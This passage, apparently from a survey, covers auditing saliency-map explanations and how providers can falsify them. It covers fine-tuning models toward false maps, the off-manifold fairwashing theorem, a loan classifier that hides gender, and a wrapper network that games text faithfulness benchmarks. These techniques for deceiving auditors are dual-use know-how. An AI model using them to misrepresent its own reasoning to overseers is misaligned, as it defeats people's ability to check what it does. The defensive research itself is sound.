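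The choice of siblings also affects the comparison. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between maps more than changing the order of the data did, but the difference was smaller on images. An auditor who gave every sibling the same initial weights could therefore underestimate the normal disagreement between maps and accuse an honest provider of manipulation.

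Researchers have used this kind of baseline to judge manipulated explanations. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) examines attention weights, which show how strongly a text model draws on each word and which some people read as a saliency map. Earlier work had kept a trained model fixed and searched, for each input, for different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. The 2019 paper compares these altered weights with those of eight ordinary models trained from different seeds. On a set of film reviews, attention hardly varied between seeds, so a large shift would stand out. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, attention varied so much between seeds for patients without the disease that the altered weights looked less unusual.

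### An anomaly score for maps

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, built the normal disagreement into the test. They trained 12 ordinary ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different seeds and used them as references. For a given image, let z be the suspect's map, z_i the map of reference i, n the number of references and d a measure of how different two maps look. The anomaly score is

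A = [ (1/n) Σ_i d(z, z_i) ] / [ (2/(n(n−1))) Σ_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j) ]

The score is the suspect model's average distance from the reference models divided by the references' average distance from one another. If the references are 0.2 apart on average and the suspect is on average 0.3 from them, the score is 1.5. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 images and counted a model as detected if its average was higher than that of every reference.

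The test used 24 abnormal ResNet-50s of seven kinds. Three kinds usually had visibly lower accuracy: models trained on noisy images, models trained to resist adversarial inputs, and a model trained on restyled pictures so that it relied on shape more than texture. The other four kinds mostly looked normal on ordinary test images. Some contained backdoors, and some were trained on pictures with the number of the correct class printed in a corner. Three were trained without a particular class, such as backpacks, and one was trained on pictures with blurred faces.

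The table shows how many models of each kind the score detected. Guided backpropagation is a gradient map that ignores negative signals on the way back through the network. Caricatures are synthetic pictures, not saliency maps, and exaggerate what a layer responds to in an image.

| Kind of model | Models | Guided backprop. | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
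| Noisy training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Restyled pictures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Printed class number | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score detected all but one of the models with obvious faults. The one it missed had been trained against adversarial changes so small that it was probably close to normal. No method reliably detected the subtler faults. Integrated Gradients detected every model trained with printed class numbers but only one of the six with backdoors, while caricatures showed almost the opposite pattern.

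Denain and Steinhardt intended this to be an easy test, since their references differed only by seed and half of the backdoored models were trained on data in which 30 to 50% of the images were poisoned. They describe the results as robust to the choice of distance measure, which is true of the overall pattern, but some individual results changed a lot. With guided backpropagation, the number of backdoored models detected was four, one or five, depending on which of three networks they used to compute d. One of the measures that detected more backdoors also detected one of the missing-class models. A provider facing an accusation could reasonably ask why the auditor chose that measure.

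A much simpler accuracy test would have found the missing-class models, which had zero accuracy on the missing class. For example, a few labelled photographs of backpacks would have been enough to identify the model trained without any. The maps probably looked normal because the 50 test images came from all 1,000 classes, and a missing class affects few of them.

The choice of images also mattered for backdoors. In a second experiment, Denain and Steinhardt measured how often an image containing the trigger had a higher anomaly score than an ordinary image, where chance would be 50%. With Integrated Gradients, the figure was 94 to 99% for the six backdoored models. The same maps had missed five of these models on ordinary images. But these were plain backdoors, and the comparison would probably miss Noppel's fully disguised one.

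None of the 24 models was trained to fool saliency maps, so the results could understate or overstate how well the test detects a model that was. Location fooling moves the highlighted area to the border of every image, which should produce a very high anomaly score. Pushing one feature down the ranking changes the map much less. A fooling model passes only if its average distance from the reference models stays within their normal range, which is easier when honest models differ more from each other.

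The detection rule also produces false alarms. If the suspect is just another sibling, it is as likely as any of the 12 references to have the highest of the 13 scores, so the auditor will wrongly flag it about 8% of the time. (When scoring a reference, the auditor should leave it out of its own comparison group, because its distance of zero from itself would make it look too normal.) Lowering the rate to 1% with the same rule would take 99 references. With 12 references, trying five kinds of map and reporting any alarm could raise the rate to as much as 38%.

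### Training copies of the suspect

An auditor who can only see a model's answers can train reference models on them. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) studied this case in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, using two text classifiers. One sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 87% accuracy, and the other sorted research abstracts into seven fields with 75% accuracy.

They edited the Grad-CAM scores for each word after computing them, rather than fine-tuning the classifiers to produce false explanations. In one version they set the scores of a chosen group of words to zero, as a company might do to hide the use of gender. In another they multiplied each score by 1 + r, with r drawn at random between −k and k. They also tried reporting the wrong label with the explanation the network would give for it. An auditor with the weights could expose the edited scores by running Grad-CAM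 again, but on a fooling model that would only reproduce the false map.

Their supervised detector was a neural network trained on examples marked as honest or deceptive. It received the text, the word scores and the reported label. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the detector rarely exceeded 60% for very slight edits, but it exceeded 90% beyond a certain strength of deception. It often beat guessing even when 32% of the training examples were wrongly marked. An auditor would have difficulty getting the examples, because they would need explanations from the suspect that they already knew to be honest.

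The unsupervised checks train 35 copies of the suspect model to predict the labels it reported. The auditor then draws Grad-CAM maps for each copy. The consistency check averages these maps and measures how far the suspect's explanations are from the average. If they are much further away than the copies' maps typically are, the suspect's explanations may be false.

The usefulness check trains a new classifier for the suspect's explanations and for each copy's, to predict the reported label from the text and its word scores. If predictions from the suspect's explanations are much less accurate than those from the copies' explanations, the suspect's explanations may be false.

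On the film reviews, the checks reliably detected random noise at k = 0.8, where each score is multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8. With less noise, they missed at least the hardest case. The consistency check also reliably detected small omissions, but the usefulness check did much worse, probably because the remaining words are enough to work out the label in most reviews. A false map that still reveals the prediction can therefore pass the usefulness check.

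Schneider and colleagues show when the consistency check should fail. Let a_i be the suspect's honest score for word i and m_i the copies' average. Random noise adds (k²/3) Σ a_i² to the suspect's squared distance from the average, and detection is hard when this added distance is much smaller than the honest disagreement, Σ (a_i − m_i)². At k = 0.8, the added distance is about 21% of the sum of the squared scores. They found that detection was harder when the copies had more varied architectures and training sets, as this condition predicts. An auditor who doesn't know the suspect's architecture may have to use such varied copies.

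For omissions, hiding a word adds roughly the square of its usual score. Hiding one word with a score of 2 adds about 4, while hiding two words with a score of 1 each adds only about 2. This helps an auditor looking for one important forbidden feature, but a provider could make detection harder by spreading the forbidden information over many minor ones.

Copies have another advantage that Schneider and colleagues did not test. In the earlier decoy example, the suspect uses only field B, but its false map ranks the more accurate field A first. A reference model trained on the correct labels will rely mainly on A, so its map will agree with the false one. A copy trained on the suspect's predictions has to use B, because B completely determines those predictions, and an honest map of the copy will rank B first.

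The same approach might work on Heo's income classifier. Training a copy to match the suspect model's predictions does not train it to match the manipulated gradients. If the suspect model's predictions depend on race, the copy's saliency map may show that dependence. However, the copy could use a feature correlated with race instead, and ordinary variation between copies would still cause false alarms.

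Schneider and colleagues also tested whether people notice deception. They recruited 200 people online and kept 140 after removing those who answered too quickly or gave the same answer every time. Each person saw 25 film reviews, each with a label and highlighted words, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct. In the deceptive cases, the label was the opposite of the network's prediction, and words were highlighted to support it. The average rating was 3.74 for honest cases and 3.58 for deceptive ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but far too small to help anyone judge a single explanation. The experiment measured whether people accept a false label, which should be easier to notice than a false map attached to a correct label.

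### Comparing responses to the same change

When two models' maps differ, both maps may be right. Of two equally accurate income models, for example, one may rely on education and the other on occupation. One or both maps may also be false. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about what the models do.

The auditor can get this evidence by making the same change to the same input for both models and measuring how much each output moves. Suppose removing education lowers both models' scores by 0.3 and removing occupation lowers both by 0.05. If one map ranks education first and the other ranks occupation first, at least one must be wrong about the effects of removal, and the measurements suggest it is the one that ranks occupation first. Heo's original and fooled networks likewise had nearly identical deletion curves but different maps. If the two models respond differently, their maps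 should differ too, and matching maps would be suspicious.

An auditor may not need a reference to detect that someone has set a feature's score to zero. Schneider and colleagues prove that the omission is detectable if two inputs differ only in that feature and the model makes different decisions on them. In practice, such a pair can be hard to find and may not exist in the data.

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, developed a way to find changes to images that affect the predictions of models trained with one method but not those trained with another. They first estimate how much each training example influences each prediction, by training many models on random subsets of the data. They then look for groups of images on which models from the two methods rely on different training examples. A person inspects those images, guesses what feature they share, and adds it to other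 images to see whether the predictions change.

One comparison was between models trained with and without random cropping and flipping of the images. The method picked out pictures of spiders on webs. Adding a web to random images raised confidence in "spider" by 15% on average in the models trained with cropping and flipping, but by only 1% in those trained without. Another comparison was between bird classifiers trained from scratch and ones first trained on ImageNet. A yellow patch raised confidence in "landbird" by 12% in the models trained from scratch and lowered it by 4% in the pretrained ones.

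The search needs the training data and many training runs. An auditor who already suspects a feature, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray, can skip the search and test that feature with queries alone. But the auditor should choose which input changes to test before looking at the results. Shah and colleagues point out that some imperceptible or bizarre change will make almost any two models behave differently, and that difference is little evidence of which features they normally use.

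Honest siblings also respond differently from one another. Apicella and colleagues compared occlusion maps as well as gradient maps and found broadly the same pattern of disagreement in both. If the suspect's occlusion map differs from a sibling's, the two models may simply have learned to use different features.

A better use of siblings may be to measure how well an honest model's saliency map normally matches its own responses. For each sibling and the suspect, the auditor would compute the rank correlation between the model's Grad-CAM map and its occlusion map. If the siblings' correlations ranged from 0.5 to 0.7 and the suspect's was −0.1, a different choice of features would not explain the gap, because the auditor compares each map only with responses from the same model. The infill and patch size would affect the siblings' correlations too. The siblings' range would also supply the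 pass mark that deletion curves and occlusion checks lack. Denain and Steinhardt compared only visualisations, so their detection rates don't show how well this test would work. A fooling model that responds abnormally to masked inputs could still pass.

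## What can be proved about fooling and auditing

Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that a classifier's outputs on real data leave its gradient map largely undetermined. Their example, a loan classifier with three weights, is small enough to run every test by hand. Its false map passes tests that hide one field at a time, but fails when the auditor changes fields only in combinations that real applicants have. For auditors who cannot choose their own inputs, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of input features.

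### The manifold theorem

Heo and colleagues showed experimentally that fine-tuning can falsify a map while the predictions stay nearly the same. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders and colleagues ask whether such a classifier always exists. They assume that real data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface S inside the D-dimensional space of all possible inputs. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, D is 784, and they approximate the surface with d = 30.

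Let g be the classifier's score before the final softmax, ∇g its gradient map and h any target map. The theorem states that there is another classifier g̃ such that, for every x on S,

g̃(x) = g(x) and (1/D) Σ_i [∇_i g̃(x) − h_i(x)]² ≤ d/D

The two classifiers therefore have the same training, validation and test error, but the new one's map is close to the target. Anders and colleagues scale all map entries to between −0.5 and 0.5, so the largest possible mean squared error is 1. For the small pictures, the bound is 30/784, or about 0.04.

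The proof adds terms to g that vanish on real data. Near any point of S, it uses coordinates in which the first d run along the surface and the other D − d equal zero on it. The new function is

F(x) = g(x_1, …, x_d) + Σ_{i>d} h_i x_i

On the surface every added term is zero, so F equals g. But the slope of F in each off-surface direction i is h_i, whatever target the attacker chose. Such coordinates exist only locally, so the proof blends many local functions with smooth weights that sum to 1. All the local functions have the same value on the surface, so blending doesn't change the slopes. Only the d slopes along the surface can still differ from the target, each by at most 1, which gives the bound d/D.

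That last step measures slopes along directions aligned with the surface, whereas a saliency map has one entry per pixel, and for some targets the difference matters. Suppose all the data are uniformly grey pictures and the score is half the sum of the pixel values, so every entry of the gradient map is 0.5. No classifier that gives the same scores on the grey pictures can have a map of −0.5 everywhere, because brightening all the pixels equally has to raise its score. For that target, the mean squared error is at least 1, not 1/D. Even where the bound holds, it can be loose. A target with 15% of its pixels at 0.5 and the rest at zero has a mean squared error of less than 0.04 from a blank map. The safer reading is that real data determine the map's component along the surface and leave the rest free.

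The theorem covers input gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one version of LRP. It does not guarantee that a network of a given size can represent g̃, or that fine-tuning will find it.

The theorem also leaves open how g̃ behaves on masked inputs. An attacker could multiply the added terms by a factor that falls from 1 on the surface to 0 a short distance away. The map would still be false, but the network would respond to heavily masked inputs exactly as the original did, so occlusion would expose the false map. If the attacker instead lets the added terms grow with distance from the surface, the responses to masked inputs may agree with the false map. The theorem allows both networks, so it cannot settle whether perturbation tests work.

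Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a shorter argument based on the softmax weakness that Piland and colleagues tried to fix. Adding the same function k(x) to every class score changes the scores' gradients but not the probabilities, even on unrealistic inputs. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a picture of a soccer ball, for which Grad-CAM produces a wrong heatmap when computed from the raw scores. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that perturbation tests measure probabilities or accuracy. If a test measured raw scores, the effect of hiding a patch would include the change in k(x), so an occlusion map could reproduce the false saliency map.

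### Image classifiers that explain everything with "42"

Nobody can write down g̃ for a real image classifier, so Anders and colleagues approximated it by fine-tuning. Their loss was

L = Σ ‖g(x) − g̃(x)‖² + γ Σ ‖h_g̃(x) − h‖²

where h_g̃(x) is the new classifier's map for training image x. The first term keeps the outputs close to the original's, and the second pulls every map towards the target, a drawing of the number 42. They set γ to 4.

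On test images, the structural similarity between the maps and the target was about 0.8. Anders and colleagues put the change in accuracy at about 0.2%. That is about right for the two simpler datasets, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Map manipulated | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
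| Input gradient | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
| Gradient × input | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| LRP | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

These losses are smaller than most of those in Heo's experiments, though the images are also much simpler. Training the model to match the original model's outputs, rather than just to predict the correct labels, may also have kept the losses small.

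### A loan classifier under every test

The loan example has three inputs. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, income is scaled so that the highest is 1, and taxes are always 0.4 times income. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score called the logit. It converts the logit into a probability of approval, and approves the loan if the logit is above zero.

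The original classifier approves every man and rejects every woman, because gender sets the logit to 0.9 or −0.9 and income can add at most 0.1. The bank then adds 1000 × (0.4 income − taxes) to the logit. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes, but the saliency map changes completely. For a man with the highest income, the table shows the weights and the map that multiplies each weight by its input.

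| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Original map | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated map | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 |

Gender's score is still 0.9, but its share of the total (ignoring signs) has fallen from 90% to 0.1%. The bank can now present the decision as based on finances.

Anders and colleagues use the example to show that the bank can falsify the map and that their remedy, described below, restores it. The other test results here follow by arithmetic from the weights and are not from their paper. Both classifiers give this man a logit of 1.0 and an approval probability of 0.73. The auditor hides a field by setting it to zero.

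| Change to the record | Change in logit | Approval probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hide gender | −0.9 | 0.52 |
| Hide income | −400.1 | 0.00 |
| Hide taxes | +400 | 1.00 |
| Hide income and taxes together | −0.1 | 0.71 |
| Switch gender to female | −1.8 | 0.31 |

An occlusion check that hides one field at a time agrees with the false map almost perfectly. Measuring probabilities instead of logits doesn't help, since income still has by far the largest effect and gender the smallest.

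The deletion curve is just as misleading. Removing fields in the false map's order (income, gender, taxes) gives an AOPC of 0.42, the highest of the six possible orders. The original map's order gives 0.29, and random order averages 0.15. The false map would also get a perfect score on the stricter test by Edin and colleagues, which compares a map with the best order a search can find.

Setting income and taxes to zero together exposes the manipulation. The resulting record satisfies the tax rule, so the manipulation adds nothing, and the logit moves by only 0.1. Switching gender also produces a record that a real applicant could have, and it reverses the decision. Even without seeing the map, an auditor would learn from this one query that gender can decide a loan.

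Retraining reveals that the map is false only if the labels carry the same bias. If the labels are the bank's own past decisions, a new classifier trained without income and taxes would still be right every time, because gender determines those decisions. One trained without gender would do no better than chance if men and women apply equally often and have similar incomes. But if the labels record who repaid a loan, and repayment depends on income, removing the two financial fields lowers accuracy, so ROAR would support the false map.

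Comparing the manipulated classifier with the original is enough to expose the manipulation, since the two make the same decisions but have different saliency maps. The auditor could probably also use a reference model trained on the bank's decisions, because training usually starts from small weights and nothing in the data would push the weights for income and taxes to 400 and −1000.

The trick is also fragile, because an error of 0.001 in one applicant's tax entry moves the manipulated logit by 1, which is more than gender contributes. A bank whose data had rounding errors or varying tax rates would have to add a much smaller multiple, which would make its map less misleading.

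### Two meanings of "uses"

Hiding only income creates a record of an applicant who earns nothing but pays a high earner's taxes. The manipulated classifier's output changes sharply on that record, so its saliency map correctly describes its derivatives. The map misleads because a regulator will read it as a statement about real applicants.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes two things people may want from an explanation. An explanation that is true to the model credits a field if changing that field alone changes the output, even when the resulting record could never occur. An explanation that is true to the data credits a field if knowing its value changes the output one should expect for a real record. The manipulated classifier mostly uses income and taxes in the model sense and gender in the data sense.

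The dispute is best known from Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which features could be revealed. Computing one requires filling in the features not yet revealed. Their values can be drawn from the whole dataset regardless of the known features, which creates impossible records, or only from records that match the known features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites prominent researchers on both sides. Some recommend the first approach for almost all purposes, while others recommend the second for managing risk.

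Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that the model meaning can badly mislead an auditor. Suppose the other fields in a record together determine gender. A provider can then replace gender in the formula with an expression in those fields. The new model doesn't use the gender column, so gender's Shapley value is exactly zero when computed on impossible records, but the model makes the same decisions as before on all real data.

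They tested a milder version on census data by fine-tuning an income classifier to depend less on sex. The new classifier made the same prediction as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its Shapley value for sex was zero when they filled in missing features without regard to the known ones, but close to the original's when they filled them in to form realistic records.

The data meaning is also flawed, because it can credit fields the model ignores. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received some of the credit, although the model had no access to it. The loan example has the same problem. If the explanation keeps to realistic records, gender gets 0.9 for both classifiers, and income and taxes split the remainder equally, at most 0.05 each. Taxes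 get this credit even though the original classifier gives them no weight.

For loans, Chen and colleagues recommend Shapley values that are true to the model. They ranked the features of real loan applicants by each kind of Shapley value, then set the top features to their averages one after another. The ranking that was true to the model lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. But this test changes features separately, so it may favor a method that relies on combinations no applicant could achieve. In the gender example, this would be like advising someone to change their income without changing their taxes.

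For biology, they prefer the data meaning, because it doesn't matter there which of several equivalent models the computer fit. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and found more of the 40 with the explanation that spread credit among correlated genes.

Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten yes-or-no features and calculated each feature's average gain in accuracy. The results agreed with the Shapley values of a single fixed model, calculated using only realistic records. Frye and colleagues also prove that, as a model approaches the true probabilities of the labels, those Shapley values come to depend only on the data. A retraining test therefore gives information about a suspect model only to the extent that the model has learned what the data contain. A biased loan classifier tested against repayment labels does not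 meet this condition, because its decisions do not follow the true probability of repayment.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise that sets features independently, as the model meaning requires, but averages only over the resulting records that a second classifier labels realistic. Changing the model's outputs on records labeled unrealistic has no effect on the explanation. The method depends less on correlations than the one that matches known features, but it can't separate fields as tightly linked as income and taxes, because a realistic change to one almost always changes the other.

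The data meaning seems the better starting point for a discrimination audit, because the people a bank rejects are real applicants. But the best evidence satisfies both meanings. For example, switching an applicant's gender changes one field and leaves the record realistic, so the result does not depend on which meaning the auditor prefers.

### Projecting the map onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose to keep only the part of the gradient that real data determine. At a given input, let P be the projection onto the directions that run along the data surface. The corrected map is

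ĥ(x) = P ∇g(x)

If two classifiers give the same output everywhere on the surface, their slopes along it are also equal, so their corrected maps are identical. In the loan example, the correction changes both the original and the manipulated weights to 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes.

For images, the auditor has to estimate the surface. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional plane through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed on CIFAR-10, where an image's nearest neighbours are different pictures rather than slight variations of it. For CIFAR-10, they instead trained an autoencoder for each class, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it, and estimated the surface from the directions in which the reconstruction changes most as the code changes. The computation took about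 48 hours on four graphics cards, and they expect ImageNet to be difficult and require a lot of computation.

After projection, the drawing of "42" largely disappeared, and the manipulated networks' maps looked like the original networks' maps. Anders and colleagues then attacked the projected maps using the same fine-tuning method. These maps moved much less towards the target than ordinary maps had, even with γ raised from 4 to 9. The theory predicts this, because changing the slope along the surface changes how the score varies from one real image to the next, which the first term in the loss penalises. However, the experiments used only small images and one target. An attacker might also exploit errors in the auditor's estimate of the surface, since any off-surface direction wrongly included in P can be manipulated.

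Projection has a more basic weakness with fields that take only two values. Suppose the bank uses a nonlinear model and replaces 0.9 × gender in the logit with 1.35 × gender − 0.45 × gender³. The new term is still 0.9 for men and −0.9 for women, so no decision changes, but the slope with respect to gender is now zero for every applicant, and projection cannot restore it.

### How many samples an audit needs

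Perturbation tests and projection both require access that a provider may refuse. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor with much less access. This auditor receives n inputs drawn at random from real data, with the model's decision and the provider's explanation for each. Rejected job applicants who pooled their letters would be in this position, unable to submit new applications to test the model.

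In this framework, an explanation for input x is a region R_x around x and a simple rule g_x meant to match the model f inside it. For a gradient map, the rule is a linear classifier and the region is a small ball. The local loss is how often the rule is wrong about real inputs in its region:

L(x) = Pr[ g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R_x ]

The explainability loss L_γ is the share of real inputs whose local loss is at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses. If γ is 0.1, for example, L_γ is the share of explanations that are wrong about at least a tenth of their region.

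How hard it is to estimate L_γ depends on the locality λ. This is the probability that a random real input falls in a given region, taken for the smallest region the provider uses. Let ε₁ be the auditor's tolerance for error in γ and ε₂ the tolerance for error in the estimated share, with ε the larger of the two. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor and almost any data distribution, there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

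n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the auditor therefore needs a number of samples roughly proportional to 1/λ.

An auditor learns almost nothing from a single input about how often the rule is wrong in that input's region. The auditor needs several inputs from the same region, and small regions rarely receive that many. To show that pooling weak evidence from many regions doesn't remove this need, the proof constructs two families of classifiers that have different explainability losses but look statistically identical until enough samples land in the same region.

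They also give a method that works with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. It sets some inputs aside and uses the rest to check the explanations for them. With γ and ε₁ both at 0.1, the second term is 10,000/λ. That comes to a million samples if every region contains at least 1% of the data, which is a lot but conceivable for a large bank.

The regions can be far smaller for high-dimensional data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation whose region is a ball either is wrong about at least a sixth of that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. In 20 dimensions, that is less than one input in a billion. They argue that saliency maps for photographs are at least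 as local, because the linear rule implied by one picture's map would classify almost no other natural picture correctly.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports this conclusion for explanations whose rule is constant within each region. The number of samples needed grows with the number of inputs that lie outside one another's regions and have both decisions nearby. The paper also shows that knowing the classifier completely may not be enough to learn how often it makes each decision in a region, because that depends on where real inputs fall.

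Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude Shapley values from this framework because those values have no obvious region. A heatmap has no stated region either, so an auditor would have to choose the size of the ball, and a provider could dispute that choice.

They also stress that a low explainability loss is necessary but not sufficient for trust. In the loan example, a linear rule with the manipulated weights matches the bank's decision for every real applicant, and so does one with the original weights. Even when the region includes all applicants, which makes λ equal to 1, the easiest possible case, an auditor with unlimited data would find a loss of exactly zero for the false explanation. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) reports a similar problem in experiments, where misleading explanation models closely matched an unfair model's decisions, even for people the provider had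 not tuned them on.

### Choosing queries and reading weights

The lower bound applies to an auditor who has to wait for real inputs to fall in the right region. It doesn't apply to occlusion checks and deletion curves, because the auditor constructs the inputs and measures the response to a chosen change rather than the explainability loss. But the constructed inputs usually lie off the data manifold, where the theorem by Anders and colleagues shows that the provider is free to change the model. Researchers have used this freedom in experiments to build models that pass the tests. Switching the gender on a loan application avoids both the wait for suitable real inputs and the move off the manifold.

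In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) calculate how many queries a switching test needs. The auditor submits pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature and looks for a pair that receives different decisions. If a share ε of all possible pairs would reveal the feature's influence, the chance that n random pairs all miss it is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that chance below δ, the auditor needs on the order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) pairs. If 1% of pairs would reveal the influence, about 300 pairs are enough for 95% confidence. The number of pairs needed does not depend on how many features there are, and the test uses no explanations.

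Honest explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. In one experiment by Yadav and colleagues, on a decision tree for census income, random pairs needed an average of 248 queries to find that the tree used gender, while a method that read the tree's decision paths needed 11. But if the provider might lie about the explanations, the auditor has to verify them first. For one common kind of explanation, checking to within a margin Δ takes about 1/Δ² samples. Testing pairs directly takes about 1/Δ when a share Δ of pairs would reveal the influence. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who expects lies should ignore the explanations and test the pairs.

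No number of queries helps if the provider answers them with a different model from the one it deploys. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the auditor's queries. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is to give a third-party auditor more access, either to the model's parameters or to the training data.

ROAR needs the training data, so the lower bound doesn't apply to it either. Training copies on the suspect model's decisions, as Schneider and colleagues did, requires no extra access, but the lower bound still doesn't apply because this method doesn't estimate the explainability loss.

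An auditor with the weights could discover the loan manipulation by hand, because the weights for income and taxes are enormous and cancel for anyone who pays 40% tax. This kind of inspection doesn't work for large networks. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) proves that even for a compact logic circuit with yes-or-no inputs, checking that one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete. A single pair of inputs can prove that a feature matters, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that it doesn't. With complete access, it is therefore much easier to show that a model uses a forbidden feature than to show that it doesn't.

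## Models built to pass the tests

Masked inputs look unlike real data, so a model can learn to recognise them and apply a different rule to them. The theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* does not rule this out. A provider who knew which test was coming could therefore add a term to the fine-tuning loss that rewards a good score on that test, alongside the terms for accurate predictions and a false map. The result would be an adaptive fooling model, that is, one also built to pass the tests meant to expose it.

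The evidence that a model could be built to pass the tests comes from text classifiers and small tabular datasets, not from image networks. Researchers have tested their defences mostly on the same tabular datasets, and often only against attackers who did not know about the defences.

### A better score from the same map

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, attacked two measures of faithfulness for text. Let f be the model's confidence in its predicted label, x the full text and e the 10% of words that the map ranks highest. Then

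comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

Higher is better for both. Comprehensiveness is one point on a deletion curve, and sufficiency is close to one point on an insertion curve.

Hsia and colleagues put a second network in front of the classifier rather than fine-tuning the classifier itself. They trained the second network to recognise whether a text was intact, had lost its top-ranked words or contained only those words. Intact texts went to the original classifier. For the altered texts, the combined model gave the predicted label a confidence of zero if the top-ranked words were missing and one if only those words remained.

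The table shows the scores on a set of film reviews, before and after they added the wrapper.

| Map | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

The wrapped classifier gave the same predictions and explanations as the original for intact reviews and differed only on reviews with words removed. When the top-ranked words were removed, average confidence was 77.7% for the original classifier but only 1.6% for the wrapped one. Sufficiency had less room to rise, because the original classifier's average confidence was already 85.8% on the top-ranked words alone.

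The last row matters most for an audit. Randomly chosen words contain no information about what the classifier relies on, yet with the wrapper they scored higher on comprehensiveness than any real map did without it. The other rows show the weaker result that a score can rise without any change in the map's quality.

The wrapper worked even though it did not always tell damaged texts from intact ones. On the film reviews, it was right 85% of the time for random words and 91 to 94% of the time for the other maps. But on two of the five datasets, F1 (a measure of accuracy) fell by up to 1.5 points on intact texts, presumably because the wrapper mistook some of them for damaged ones.

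An auditor could catch this wrapper in a few ways. One is to measure the random baseline on the suspect model itself. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate wrapper for each kind of map, and they don't report how the attention wrapper responds when random words are missing. If its confidence collapses then too, the attention map will look no better than random. To pass this check, a provider would need a model that reacts to losing the map's top-ranked words but not to losing other words. The score of 0.89 is also suspicious because the best ordinary map reached 0.38, although a more careful provider could aim for an ordinary score. Anyone who can read the code will also find a second network with a switch in it, unless the provider merges the two networks, as Wang and colleagues did with their facade.

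### A test that trains its own model

EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, uses a separate evaluator model instead of querying the suspect model on masked inputs. The tester trains the evaluator on randomly masked texts with their correct labels, then gives it only the words that an explanation highlights. If the evaluator's accuracy is much lower than the suspect model's, the explanation contains little real evidence for the label.

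Jethani and colleagues designed the test to catch explanations that encode the prediction. For example, a system might highlight a full stop when it classifies a review as positive and a comma when it classifies one as negative. Anyone who knows the code can read the prediction from the highlighted punctuation, even though the punctuation isn't evidence that the review is positive or negative.

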